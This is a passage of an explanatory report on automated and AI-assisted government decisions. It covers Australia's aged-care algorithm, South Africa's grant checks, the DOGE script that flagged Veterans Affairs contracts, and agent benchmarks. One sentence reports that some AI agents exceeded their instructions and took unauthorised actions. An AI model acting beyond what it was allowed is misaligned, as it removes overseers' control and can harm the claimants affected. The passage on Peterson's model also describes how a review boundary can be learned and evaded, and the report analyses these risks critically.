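Australia kept human assessors in home care for older people but removed their authority over the result. In 2021 a royal commission recommended a single assessment process for aged care. The government's response included the Integrated Assessment Tool, according to a review of trial data in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Since November 2025 the tool has determined how much support people receive under the Support at Home programme.

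An assessor asks an older person about their physical, social and personal circumstances and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another assigns a priority category. The assessor can't change either, even if the result is clinically inappropriate. The government chose this rule in the 2024–25 Budget, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, and officials admitted they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a parliamentary committee heard that the assessor still helps the person plan their support.

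The department's reason is that money is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently. That is a serious argument, since assessors who could freely override the tool might give very different amounts to people with the same needs. But consistency is only valuable if the tool measures need well. An expert commentary in Aged Care Insite argues that the tool's errors compound because it combines 11 separate measures, each with its own error rate, though the errors could also partly cancel out. Its stronger point is that no study has examined how well the combined assessment predicts the services people need or what happens to them.

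People who disagree with a result can ask for an internal review, and 834 had done so by March 2026. Of about 800 requests that the committee heard about, the department had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), a policy paper by an independent member of parliament, reports that reviewers can only reassess the person and enter the information again. If the first assessor recorded everything correctly and the algorithm still gave too little, the second assessor should get the same result, so the share of decisions changed is a poor measure of the tool's accuracy.

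A review can take up to 90 days, a long time for someone frail. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* describes John Wilson, a 91-year-old who had been ill with sepsis. He received a low priority and died before any government funding arrived. His case shows how a remedy can come too late, though it can't show that the tool ranked him wrongly. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists the tool, co-payments and rising prices among the causes of faster decline and earlier admission to hospital or residential care.

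The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that by early July the Senate had passed a bill for human override despite the government's opposition, and the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had promised some form of human oversight. The Ombudsman's report followed on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), it found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that the public could not see how an assessor's answers produced a result.

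The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. It isn't one in Rystrøm's classification, because the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes its algorithm as rules-based, which means experts could in principle read it. The tool was opaque because the department had not published enough about it. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

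The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that this work used older versions of the tool and took place under older law. The investigation didn't examine whether the results were clinically right, so it is still unclear how many people the tool has placed at the wrong level.

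The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. Chaney, who has introduced a bill to require human override of high-risk automated decisions across the federal government, objects in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* that the government's fix covers only "clearly incorrect" results. Under that standard, officials could correct an absurd result, but probably not one that is a single funding level too low. In November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

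### Blame without control

Families who are angry about a result may blame the assessor, because that is the person they have met. Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest to a failure in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' mistakes.

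Elish's argument is a warning for supporters of the tool view, who want a person to answer for every decision. The senior official named in a deeming provision can change the system or stop using it, but a junior reviewer with 135 seconds per case cannot. If the agency later points out that a human approved each refusal, the reviewer has mainly protected the agency from blame.

Senior officials can also lose control while keeping their formal powers. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, distinguishes the right to decide from the capacity to process the information a decision depends on, drawing on Chinese imperial history. In the Tang dynasty, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past a slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports ahead of others, which let them influence which problems the emperor treated as urgent without having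 to take the throne or forge a document.

Niu thinks AI systems can gain a similar position when they find, rank and summarise documents and draft recommendations. Suppose a language model condenses a 60-page disability claim into one page and leaves out a specialist's letter. The official who reads the summary can still approve the claim, but sees no reason to. She could read the full file, but doing so for every claim would defeat the purpose of the summaries. It is therefore rational for her to depend on the system, even if she is neither lazy nor biased.

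Niu tested one implication by comparing countries from 2016 to 2024. Those with more capable and digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that efficient administrations may deal with their failures internally, where voters and journalists never see them. They may also have fewer failures, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The argument about how control moves is more convincing than this evidence, because it depends only on the ordinary fact that checking a record takes longer than approving a draft.

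### Designs that help

Referring hard cases to people makes the best use of their time. In the arithmetic above, reviewers made decisions worse where the system was usually right and better where it often failed, so an agency should send them the cases where the system often fails. The disability scheme's proposed program for assistive technology would do this by approving simple claims and passing the rest to staff. But referral works only if the program can recognise a hard case. Robodebt's averaging gave no sign of one, since it produced as precise a figure for a casual worker as for someone with a steady wage.

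Random sampling can find errors that a program doesn't flag. An official decides a sample of cases afresh, without seeing the system's answers, and the agency compares the two sets of results. If the system gets 2% of cases wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The chance of finding an error that affects one case in a thousand falls to about 14%, so rare problems need larger samples or extra checks on the groups most at risk. The official also has to compare each case with the statute rather than assume the automation is lawful, as the agencies that checked job seekers' cancelled payments did.

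An agency that records overrides can use them to find flaws in the rule. If assessors across the country keep raising the funding level for people with dementia, the algorithm probably gives dementia too little weight, and correcting it would also help people whose assessors never objected. Records can also show which reviewers improve decisions, which matters if they differ as much as the bail judges did. But if every override requires a long form, reviewers may agree with the system to avoid filling it in. An agency can reduce this risk by sometimes asking for reasons when reviewers agree with the system, and by adding a few test cases with known errors to their work, much as airports insert images of fake weapons to test the staff who screen bags. A reviewer who approves these errors needs more time, better information or more training, and the agency can learn this before the reviewer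 misses an error in a real case.

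## Who answers for an automated decision

A reviewer with two minutes per case is rarely the right person to blame for a wrong refusal, but it can be hard to find who is. Suppose a department buys a model that flags probable benefit fraud, and it wrongly flags a widow whose husband's pension arrived in one large payment. The supplier's engineers wrote the training program but never saw the widow's claim. The department's analysts chose the training records without knowing what the model would learn from them. A manager set the score at which payments stop, and a caseworker stopped the widow's because the procedure required it. Each had some of the knowledge and control that blame requires, but perhaps none had enough of both.

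### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The operator of an ordinary machine has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, because the machine behaves the same way under the same conditions. A learning machine can change its own rules while in use, so its makers and operators may not be able to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for behaviour they couldn't predict. Society could give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

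The argument doesn't apply to government systems that run on hand-written programs, because those programs can't change their own rules. When one goes wrong, the usual difficulty is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who is to blame, even though several of those officials could have prevented the harm. Robodebt doesn't fit Matthias's description, because investigators could name officials who knew of the legal warning.

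One reply to Matthias is that an organisation can be legally accountable even if nobody identifies a culpable individual, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. Political accountability doesn't require personal fault either, because a minister answers to parliament for all of the department's work, including work they knew nothing about. Under administrative accountability, an agency answers to ombudsmen and auditors, who can criticise it as a body. Matthias's argument concerns moral blame and the kinds of legal liability that depend on fault, so it doesn't undermine most of this accountability.

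But when an agency pays compensation, taxpayers bear the cost, and the officials who chose the system may lose nothing. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates the gap in culpability from a gap in public accountability. The second opens when, for example, a departmental secretary is liable for a decision but can't explain it. Closing that gap takes a forum that can find out what rule the system applied and, preferably, change the rule.

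### Legislatures

Legislatures have the most power over encoded policy but often know the least about it. They can rewrite a statute or ban a system, but their procedures deal with bills and regulations, not software. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, describe a "deficient scrutiny problem" in the United Kingdom. They see little sign that anyone checks systems against equality, data protection and human rights law during design or purchase. Parliament doesn't inspect systems before departments start using them, and courts that hear a challenge later may defer to the government without examining the software.

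The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had listed at least 55 automated systems in British government by 2024. For at least 29 of them, the developer was unknown or undisclosed. One system selects immigration cases for officers to act on, using criteria that include nationality, age and another protected characteristic. The government blacked out that characteristic in the documents it released, so Members of Parliament can hardly debate its use. Select committees can investigate a system once it is running, but in practice they have little power to stop or alter it.

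The two authors think the main harm is that the public doesn't know whether other harms are occurring. This is plausible but hard to measure, and a missing developer's name doesn't show that a system is unlawful. They want the law to require an impact assessment during design or before purchase. If Parliament examined and approved a system directly, the system might be harder to challenge in court, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning parliamentary proceedings.

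### The South African grant case

Courts usually see one dispute and the evidence the parties bring, but they can sometimes change the rule for everyone. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is the clearest example. The government introduced it in May 2020 for working-age adults without enough money to live on, and it now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to about 8 million people. Regulations made in April 2022 required people to apply online. The social security agency then checked their means automatically by searching government databases for them and asking their banks how much money had come in that month. Anyone who receives more than R624 in a month is now ineligible for that month's grant.

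The regulations excluded people with sufficient "income or financial support" but defined neither term. The bank check in effect defined them by counting every deposit. Suppose an unemployed woman receives R700 from her sister to pay a niece's school fees. The check counts the money as income, and the woman loses that month's grant.

Two campaigning organisations sued. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa held that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other regular payments the person has a legal right to receive. He declared the regulations behind both checks invalid, along with the ban on new evidence in appeals, and ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices. The databases were so out of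 date that both sides accepted they were unreliable. The agency had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its reports, but Twala found that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients.

Defining "income" was also a large budget decision. The government estimated that the applicants' interpretation would cost up to R60 billion a year, compared with a grant budget of R33.6 billion for 2024–25. It is less clear how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government had also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, so the checks can't explain the whole fall. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the applicants' lawyers cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. When people can't submit anything new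 on appeal, a high rejection rate is only weak evidence that the first decisions were right.

Twala's order applies to the encoded rule itself, because it settles what the agency may count as income for every applicant. He could make it without reading any code, since published regulations authorised the checks and nobody disputed that the bank check counted every deposit. The order doesn't require the agency to reopen past refusals, and it doesn't specify how the agency should verify people's means without the bank check. As a narrower alternative to striking out that check, the applicants had proposed that the agency report to the court within six months on how it would fix specific defects, such as counting transfers within a household twice, and ignore the check's results until the court was satisfied. That would have involved the court much more closely in repairing the system.

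Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the agency's lawyer conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said those people could appeal and correct the record. He argued that replacing automation with human decisions for about 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online.

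The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November, and the government has put a permanent income support policy on hold until it does, as Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The agency was still running monthly bank checks in August, 19 months after Twala's judgment. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring against constitutional standards. The case supports this more modest claim better than the article's title, because the faults lay in old data and a crude definition of income, and a clerk with a spreadsheet could have used the same data and definition.

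### A right to an explanation

EU law offers the individual an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. But the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. A court-appointed expert thought that to check the assessment, she needed the formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of scores from the year surrounding the assessment.

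The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person whose credit was assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be clear enough for her to contest the decision, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. The credit agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

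The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which also covers public bodies, although national law can restrict the right. The right mainly helps with individual decisions, but a good explanation can also expose a bad rule. The unemployed woman would learn which part of the policy to challenge if the South African agency told her that it counts every deposit as income, but not if it told her only that she would have qualified with R77 less in her account. She would still need a court or the government to change that policy for anyone else.

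Judges also need explanations. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards found that British courts ruled on several uses of software during the pandemic without examining how the software worked. They propose adding audits of automated systems to the duty of candour. This duty requires public bodies to give the court the relevant facts when someone challenges a decision.

### Ombudsmen and auditors

Individual appeals are a poor way to discover a fault that affects many people. Suppose a program makes 200,000 decisions and an error affects one in a thousand. If 5% of those 200 people appeal, reviewers see ten cases and may correct each one without noticing their common cause. An ombudsman can ask for all the records, look for the pattern and find the 190 people who never complained. It can also read internal correspondence, which is how Australia's ombudsman learned why nobody had updated the software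 that cancelled job seekers' payments.

The British Post Office scandal shows how separate cases can hide a common cause. For years, courts convicted local branch managers of theft or false accounting based on figures from an accounting system called Horizon. Each trial concerned money missing from one branch. The High Court found in 2019 that the system had serious defects, after 555 claimants sued together and experts examined the software.

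Auditors can examine systems that nobody has complained about. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only three of the nine government algorithms it examined met all its basic requirements. Auditors can also investigate how an agency bought and managed its software. ArriveCAN, a Canadian border app that cost about £35 million, wrongly told thousands of travellers to quarantine. Canada's Auditor General found a "glaring disregard for basic management and contracting practices", which no traveller's appeal would have uncovered.

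These bodies can often establish what an encoded rule does and why the agency adopted it, but they generally can't order anyone to change it, as the dispute over Australia's aged care algorithm showed. Their findings have the most effect when a legislature or court takes them up.

### The company that owns the code

A supplier answers mainly to the agency that hired it, for delivering what the contract specified. If the specification misreads the statute, the supplier may still have fulfilled the contract. A claimant usually can't enforce the contract and may not know it exists. In March 2020 the British health service hired the data company Palantir for £1, under an accelerated procedure that didn't require a published tender. The contract became public only after privacy campaigners asked questions, and the health service later extended it for £23.5 million.

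Trade secrecy can also keep information from the agency itself. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The manufacturer had refused, on commercial grounds, to reveal details that would have let the police test the software for bias. The judges accepted that the refusal might be understandable, but held that the police still had to meet their equality duty themselves. A public body in this position has to negotiate access, find another way to test the product or stop using it.

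Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that claims a trade secret does not have to publish its formula, but it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the affected person may see. Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, was incompatible with EU law.

Ownership also affects who can correct a rule. An agency that doesn't own its code may have to ask and pay the supplier for every change. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards suggest that government developers could be a better choice, partly because their software is less likely to be proprietary. They also think using government developers could be cheaper, but give little evidence for this.

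### The remedies on offer

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies controls before a federal system starts work. A department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels according to the harm it could do, and publish the result. It must also test for unintended bias, tell people about the automation, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive protects the government's right to inspect proprietary software for audits and court cases. Its main weakness is that departments largely assess themselves, and a questionnaire about risk doesn't establish whether the code matches the statute.

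Outsiders can use public registers to find out which systems exist. Britain and the Netherlands have official registers, and the Public Law Project compiled an independent list of British systems. A typical entry gives a system's purpose and owner but not its detailed rules. An entry for Robodebt might have included the comparison of benefit records with tax data but not the averaging. Even that would have given a journalist or a member of parliament something to ask about.

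In Australia, Kate Chaney's bill, introduced on 7 September 2026, would require human override of high-risk decisions and make agencies disclose automation and provide a fast right of review, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

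The Attorney-General is leading that work. Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports that the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities in July 2026, three years after the Robodebt inquiry recommended legislation. A consultation that ended in January 2025 drew 41 submissions. Submitters wanted risk checks before launch, human intervention, audits and rights of review. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) also reports a survey of only 20 people, in which half wanted stricter rules for computers than for people and none wanted looser ones. Separately, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that their computer programs make with personal information.

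| Remedy | Effect on an individual decision | Effect on the encoded rule |
|---|---|---|
| South African order, under appeal | None for past refusals | Redefines "income" and strikes out both checks |
| EU right to an explanation | Helps the person contest it | May expose the rule but can't change it |
| Canada's directive | Explanation, recourse and, for high-impact systems, a human decision | Department tests the system before launch |
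| Public registers | None directly | Outsiders learn that the system exists |
| Chaney bill | Human override and faster review | Disclosure and oversight, but the main duties concern decisions |
| Attorney-General's framework | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

Most of these remedies do more for individual decisions than for the rules behind them. An override can help one person while the program keeps making the same mistake, unless someone has a duty to trace the error to the rule. The Canadian approach comes closest to examining a rule before it does harm, and would be stronger if someone outside the department compared the specification with the law.

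### After a change of government

These remedies work best when the government wants to obey the law. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models mathematically what happens when a later government wants to weaken the limits on its power. AI gives uncertain outputs, so an agency that relies on it needs fixed thresholds, standard reasons and records to make its decisions defensible. These create a stable boundary, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface", between actions that pass internal review and actions that are flagged. The boundary helps overseers catch open lawbreaking, but a new government can also locate it by submitting drafts of a policy and revising them until one passes.

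At any one point of review, the chance that at least one harmful measure passes and lasts is

1 − (1 − ρψ)ᴹ

where ρ is the chance that a single draft passes and could do serious damage, ψ is the chance that it then survives long enough to matter, and M is the number of drafts. If ρ is 2% and ψ is 50%, each draft has a 1% chance of success. A government that can try 100 drafts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but one limited to ten has only about a 10% chance. Peterson assumes that standardisation raises ρ, because lessons from one draft apply to the next, and that wider use of AI creates more places to try.

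In this model, standardisation at first reduces the total risk by deterring open abuse. Later rounds deter less and make the boundary easier to learn, so beyond some point they can increase the risk. Pressure to cut costs can push a government past that point, and its successors may only partly reverse the change because rebuilding installed systems is expensive. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Peterson accepts that clearer rules might shrink the grey area between lawful and unlawful action. If it shrank fast enough, the risk would not grow. The paper doesn't test the model on a real change of government.

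Its most useful distinction is between records that help overseers, which reduce the risk in the model, and standard criteria that insiders can learn and reuse, which increase it. Peterson therefore recommends limiting how many versions political leaders can submit for review, separating reviewers from the officials who carry out policies, and making remedies fast. A benefits agency could apply this by denying ministers direct access to its test system and having an independent body approve changes to thresholds.

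A successor can also change the encoded policy, and how easily depends on where it is written. South Africa's government set its income threshold and authorised the bank checks in published regulations, which gave the applicants something to challenge. If the threshold had existed only as a software setting, a later minister could have had it lowered without telling anyone outside the agency. A successor could weaken the safeguards too. Canada's directive is a policy of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, so a new government could weaken it without legislation, whereas if Australia's Parliament passed the Chaney bill, a later government would need another vote in Parliament to repeal it.

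## Whether language-model agents change the answer

Changing a threshold in a conventional program usually takes a programmer, but anyone who can write plain instructions can change a prompt. An official can write "accept late claims in exceptional circumstances", and a large language model will apply the sentence to every file it receives. A programmer would have had to define "exceptional" in advance, whereas the model can interpret the word as each case arrives.

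### Policy in a prompt

A conventional program can accept the man who claims disability support on day 120, after four months in hospital, only if its list of exceptional facts includes hospital stays. Otherwise it can only reject him or refer him to a person. A language model can read his discharge letter and accept the claim, even if the author of the prompt never thought of hospitals. It can apply the statute's standard without replacing it with a number, as several of the tools built by Escher's mixed teams of computer scientists and law students did with "undue hardship".

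The cost is that nobody knows in advance how the model will apply the policy. A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same prompt and the same file can produce different answers. If the model accepts a certain borderline claim with probability q, two people with identical claims get different answers with probability

2q(1 − q)

which is 18% when q is 0.9. An agency could run each claim three times and take the majority answer, which would cut the figure to about 5%. It could also turn the randomness down. Neither step makes the usual answer right, and a claimant who describes the same illness in other words may still get a different result.

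The policy an agency applies can also change without any official changing it. Suppose a model accepts 30% of 10,000 late claims a year, and the supplier replaces it with a newer version that accepts 25% of similar claims. Another 500 people would lose their payments each year under the same statute and prompt. The reverse happened with the unlawful cancellations of Australian job seekers' payments, where Parliament changed the law but the software stayed the same. An agency can check for such shifts by rerunning a set of decided cases before it accepts an update, but only if it knows an update is coming.

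### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave US federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the review on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, which obtained his code, reported that he had no experience of government or health care and finished the first version of a script for sorting the contracts on his second day.

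The script used older OpenAI models that the VA already had under contract, and sent each document to a model twice. The first pass extracted details such as the supplier and the total value. The second decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. The script was not an agent, because it followed two fixed steps and could not look anything up. But its policy was written in ordinary language, which the model had to interpret.

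ProPublica published much of the prompt with comments from experts, and the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints that analysis. The core of the prompt was a scale on which Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 was necessary consultants whose work the department could not bring in-house. The model was to spare both levels and flag everything from Level 2 upwards, which the prompt described as "multiple layers removed from veterans care". Lavingia also listed services to flag, including recruitment and data management, and exceptions for audits and safety inspections.

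This was a policy about what work the department should pay outsiders to do, and it left a good deal open:

| Instruction to the model | What it left open | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spare direct patient care | Whether that includes services hospitals can't run without | The model flagged internet service for VA offices |
| Flag work that employees could easily do | Whether the department had the staff, or could hire them | The model flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason |
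| Spare compliance audits, but flag "soft services" | Which instruction prevails when a contract fits both | The model flagged many audit contracts as soft services |
| Flag diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives | What counts as one | The model flagged very few, and the opening pages of a contract rarely mention the subject |

The second row shows how poorly the prompt fit the department's situation. Lavingia told ProPublica that a hiring freeze kept the VA from hiring people to take over the work. The administration also aimed to cut about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 jobs.

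A model can apply a rule that nobody wrote, as happened with one contract. The first pass had found no information about it, and every field read "not found". The model flagged the contract anyway, on the grounds that there was no evidence of clinical support and the services could be assumed to be administrative. The contract in fact paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The published prompt had no instruction for cases where the first pass found nothing. The designers of the Dutch child benefit system also had to decide how to handle missing data, and they chose to pass those cases to an official. Nobody made that decision here, and the model in effect applied the rule that a contract should be cancelled unless something showed its value.

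Lavingia corrected the prompt as he went along. In a passage headed "Important clarifications based on past analysis errors", he told the model, for example, that managing the life cycle of drugs was munchable. Every such correction made the model flag more contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If so, the department's working criteria changed because a colleague commented on a list and Lavingia, an engineer, added a sentence to the prompt.

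The script also made plain factual mistakes. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases held the correct values. A current model that read whole contracts and checked those databases would avoid most of these errors, but someone would still have to say whether internet service counts as patient care.

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the department cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. Lavingia said he put the munchable contracts at the top of the list he gave to VA employees, and that nobody terminated a contract without human review. The department described multiple reviews by contracting experts and senior staff, but many employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

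The department's reviews had problems before the script existed. On 21 February 2025 officials received 1,049 contract actions to review in under 11 hours, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a blog post summarizing a report by the VA's inspector general. One person doing all the work would have had less than 38 seconds for each action, though several offices shared it. The $21 billion figure in the post's title came from an ordinary tracking dashboard, so the language model was not the only source of wildly wrong contract values.

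The inspector general found that the department had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions in the review (Mordowanec, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, 2026). These were worth $1.1 billion, compared with the $120.9 billion the department first reported (Oliverio, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, 2026). Those figures cover the whole cost-cutting drive, so they can't show how many contracts the department ended because of the script. The terminations generally met the legal requirements (Heckman, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, 2026), which shows that a cancellation can follow contracting law even if the criteria behind it were poor.

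### What governments let models do

Much of the official use of language models is advisory. Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, questionnaires and other material from its hospital inspections. According to FedScoop, the same office criticised the department for giving clinical staff chat tools, including Copilot Chat, without proper oversight, which created risks for patients and made errors harder to monitor. The department is also testing a system that drafts clinical notes.

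Advice of this kind still affects decisions. A model that summarises a file chooses what to include and how to present it. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls these choices "discretionary micro-decisions".

Some agencies now let systems carry out several steps of a task. The US Food and Drug Administration announced in December 2025 that its staff could use agents for multi-step work, including parts of its review of products before they reach the market. Staff choose whether to use the agents. Estonia's Bürokratt is moving in a similar direction.

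In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister responsible for public procurement. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister and gave Diella no legal power of its own, so an official or public body with the authority to award contracts must still do so.

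A system's formal role is a poor guide to how much it decides. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the lender drew strongly on the score. The same test would suit the VA script's list, which put the contracts labelled "munchable" at the top. If VA officials had cancelled nearly everything on the list, the script would have made most of the decisions despite having no formal power. ProPublica's count of two dozen cancellations is too low to suggest that this happened, but it is a minimum.

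Agents that can act may also take actions nobody has authorised, a risk that advisory systems largely avoid. AI laboratories reported in 2026 that some of their agents had exceeded their instructions in this way. A department that lets an agent write to claimants or stop payments therefore has to restrict its access to those functions, because instructions in the prompt may not be enough.

### Whether tests can show that a model follows policy

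An agency that wants to know whether an agent is reliable will probably look first at benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks for language-model agents and found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use. They took the criteria from seven theories of administration and automation. A suitable benchmark would:

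- break work into meaningful tasks and join them into a process, where a mistake in one task affects the next
- use realistic tasks in realistic proportions
- include work that public bodies do, or work under the same legal requirements
- report cost and fairness as well as accuracy

The biggest gaps were in public-sector relevance and in the range of measures. Rystrøm and colleagues also cite research finding that more than 80% of benchmarks reported only whether answers exactly matched the expected ones.

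The criterion about whole processes matters because failures often start before or after the decision. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, could treat an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud. A test that gave an agent a complete file and scored its conclusion would have missed that problem because it would not have checked what the agent did when nobody replied.

The finding implies that a benefits agency can learn little from a high published score about how well an agent would handle the agency's own claims. It does not show that agents apply policy badly. The criteria describe an ideal benchmark, and Rystrøm and colleagues deliberately ignored how difficult it would be to build.

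Tests of policy-following do exist in commerce. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues gave agents written airline and retail policies and had them deal with simulated customers. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the retail tasks, its rate of succeeding in all of eight attempts was below 25%. Newer models score much higher, but the measure is still useful because an average can hide inconsistency. An agent that handles a case correctly 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of doing so eight times in a row:

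0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An agency could build a similar test from its own past cases, preferably ones settled by a court or tribunal. Running each case several times would measure consistency, and changing only a claimant's name or the style of a letter would show whether irrelevant details affect the result. The agency would still need to decide what counts as correct. Where two experienced officials would reasonably disagree about "exceptional circumstances", the test can show which way the model tends to decide, but the agency has to decide whether it wants that tendency.

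### A model for the facts and a program for the rule

One way to limit the model's influence is to let it gather facts and leave the decision to a conventional program. Suppose a woman on the benefit in the Robodebt example uploads a payslip. The model reads it and records that she earned $700 in the fortnight. A program then applies the free area of $100 and the taper of 50 cents:

$500 − 0.5 × ($700 − $100) = $200

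With this division of labour, the program always gives the same answer for the same facts, and it can print the calculation. An official can compare the figure of $700 with the payslip. Schmitz and Bryson want this kind of check, which a risk score doesn't allow. The division of labour could also have helped with Robodebt's central problem. Averaging saved the work of collecting fortnightly records, and a model that could read thousands of payslips would have weakened the excuse for using annual records.

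The remaining errors can add up. If a decision depends on ten facts and the model gets each right 99% of the time, it gets all ten right in about 90% of cases, assuming the errors are independent. Across 100,000 claims, it would get at least one fact wrong in nearly 10,000, although some of these errors would not change the payment. The program can't detect the errors because it receives a number and has no access to the document.

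Legal facts also often contain a judgement, which is a more basic difficulty. If the payslip covers 10 to 23 June but the benefit fortnight runs from 3 to 16 June, someone has to choose how to divide the $700, and the choice may affect the payment. In the South African grant case, the question was whether the sister's transfer was "income"; its amount was never in doubt. If a designer has the model fill in a field marked "income", the model's entry will already contain an answer to that legal question when the program starts.

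Vague standards make this worse. A program can apply the rule "pay if efforts are reasonable" once the model has recorded that they were. An auditor who read only the program's code would find nothing wrong, even though the model had made the whole decision while filling in the form. To prevent this, designers would have to limit the model to facts that a person could check against a document, such as dates and amounts, and send all other questions to an official.

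### A legal architecture for agents

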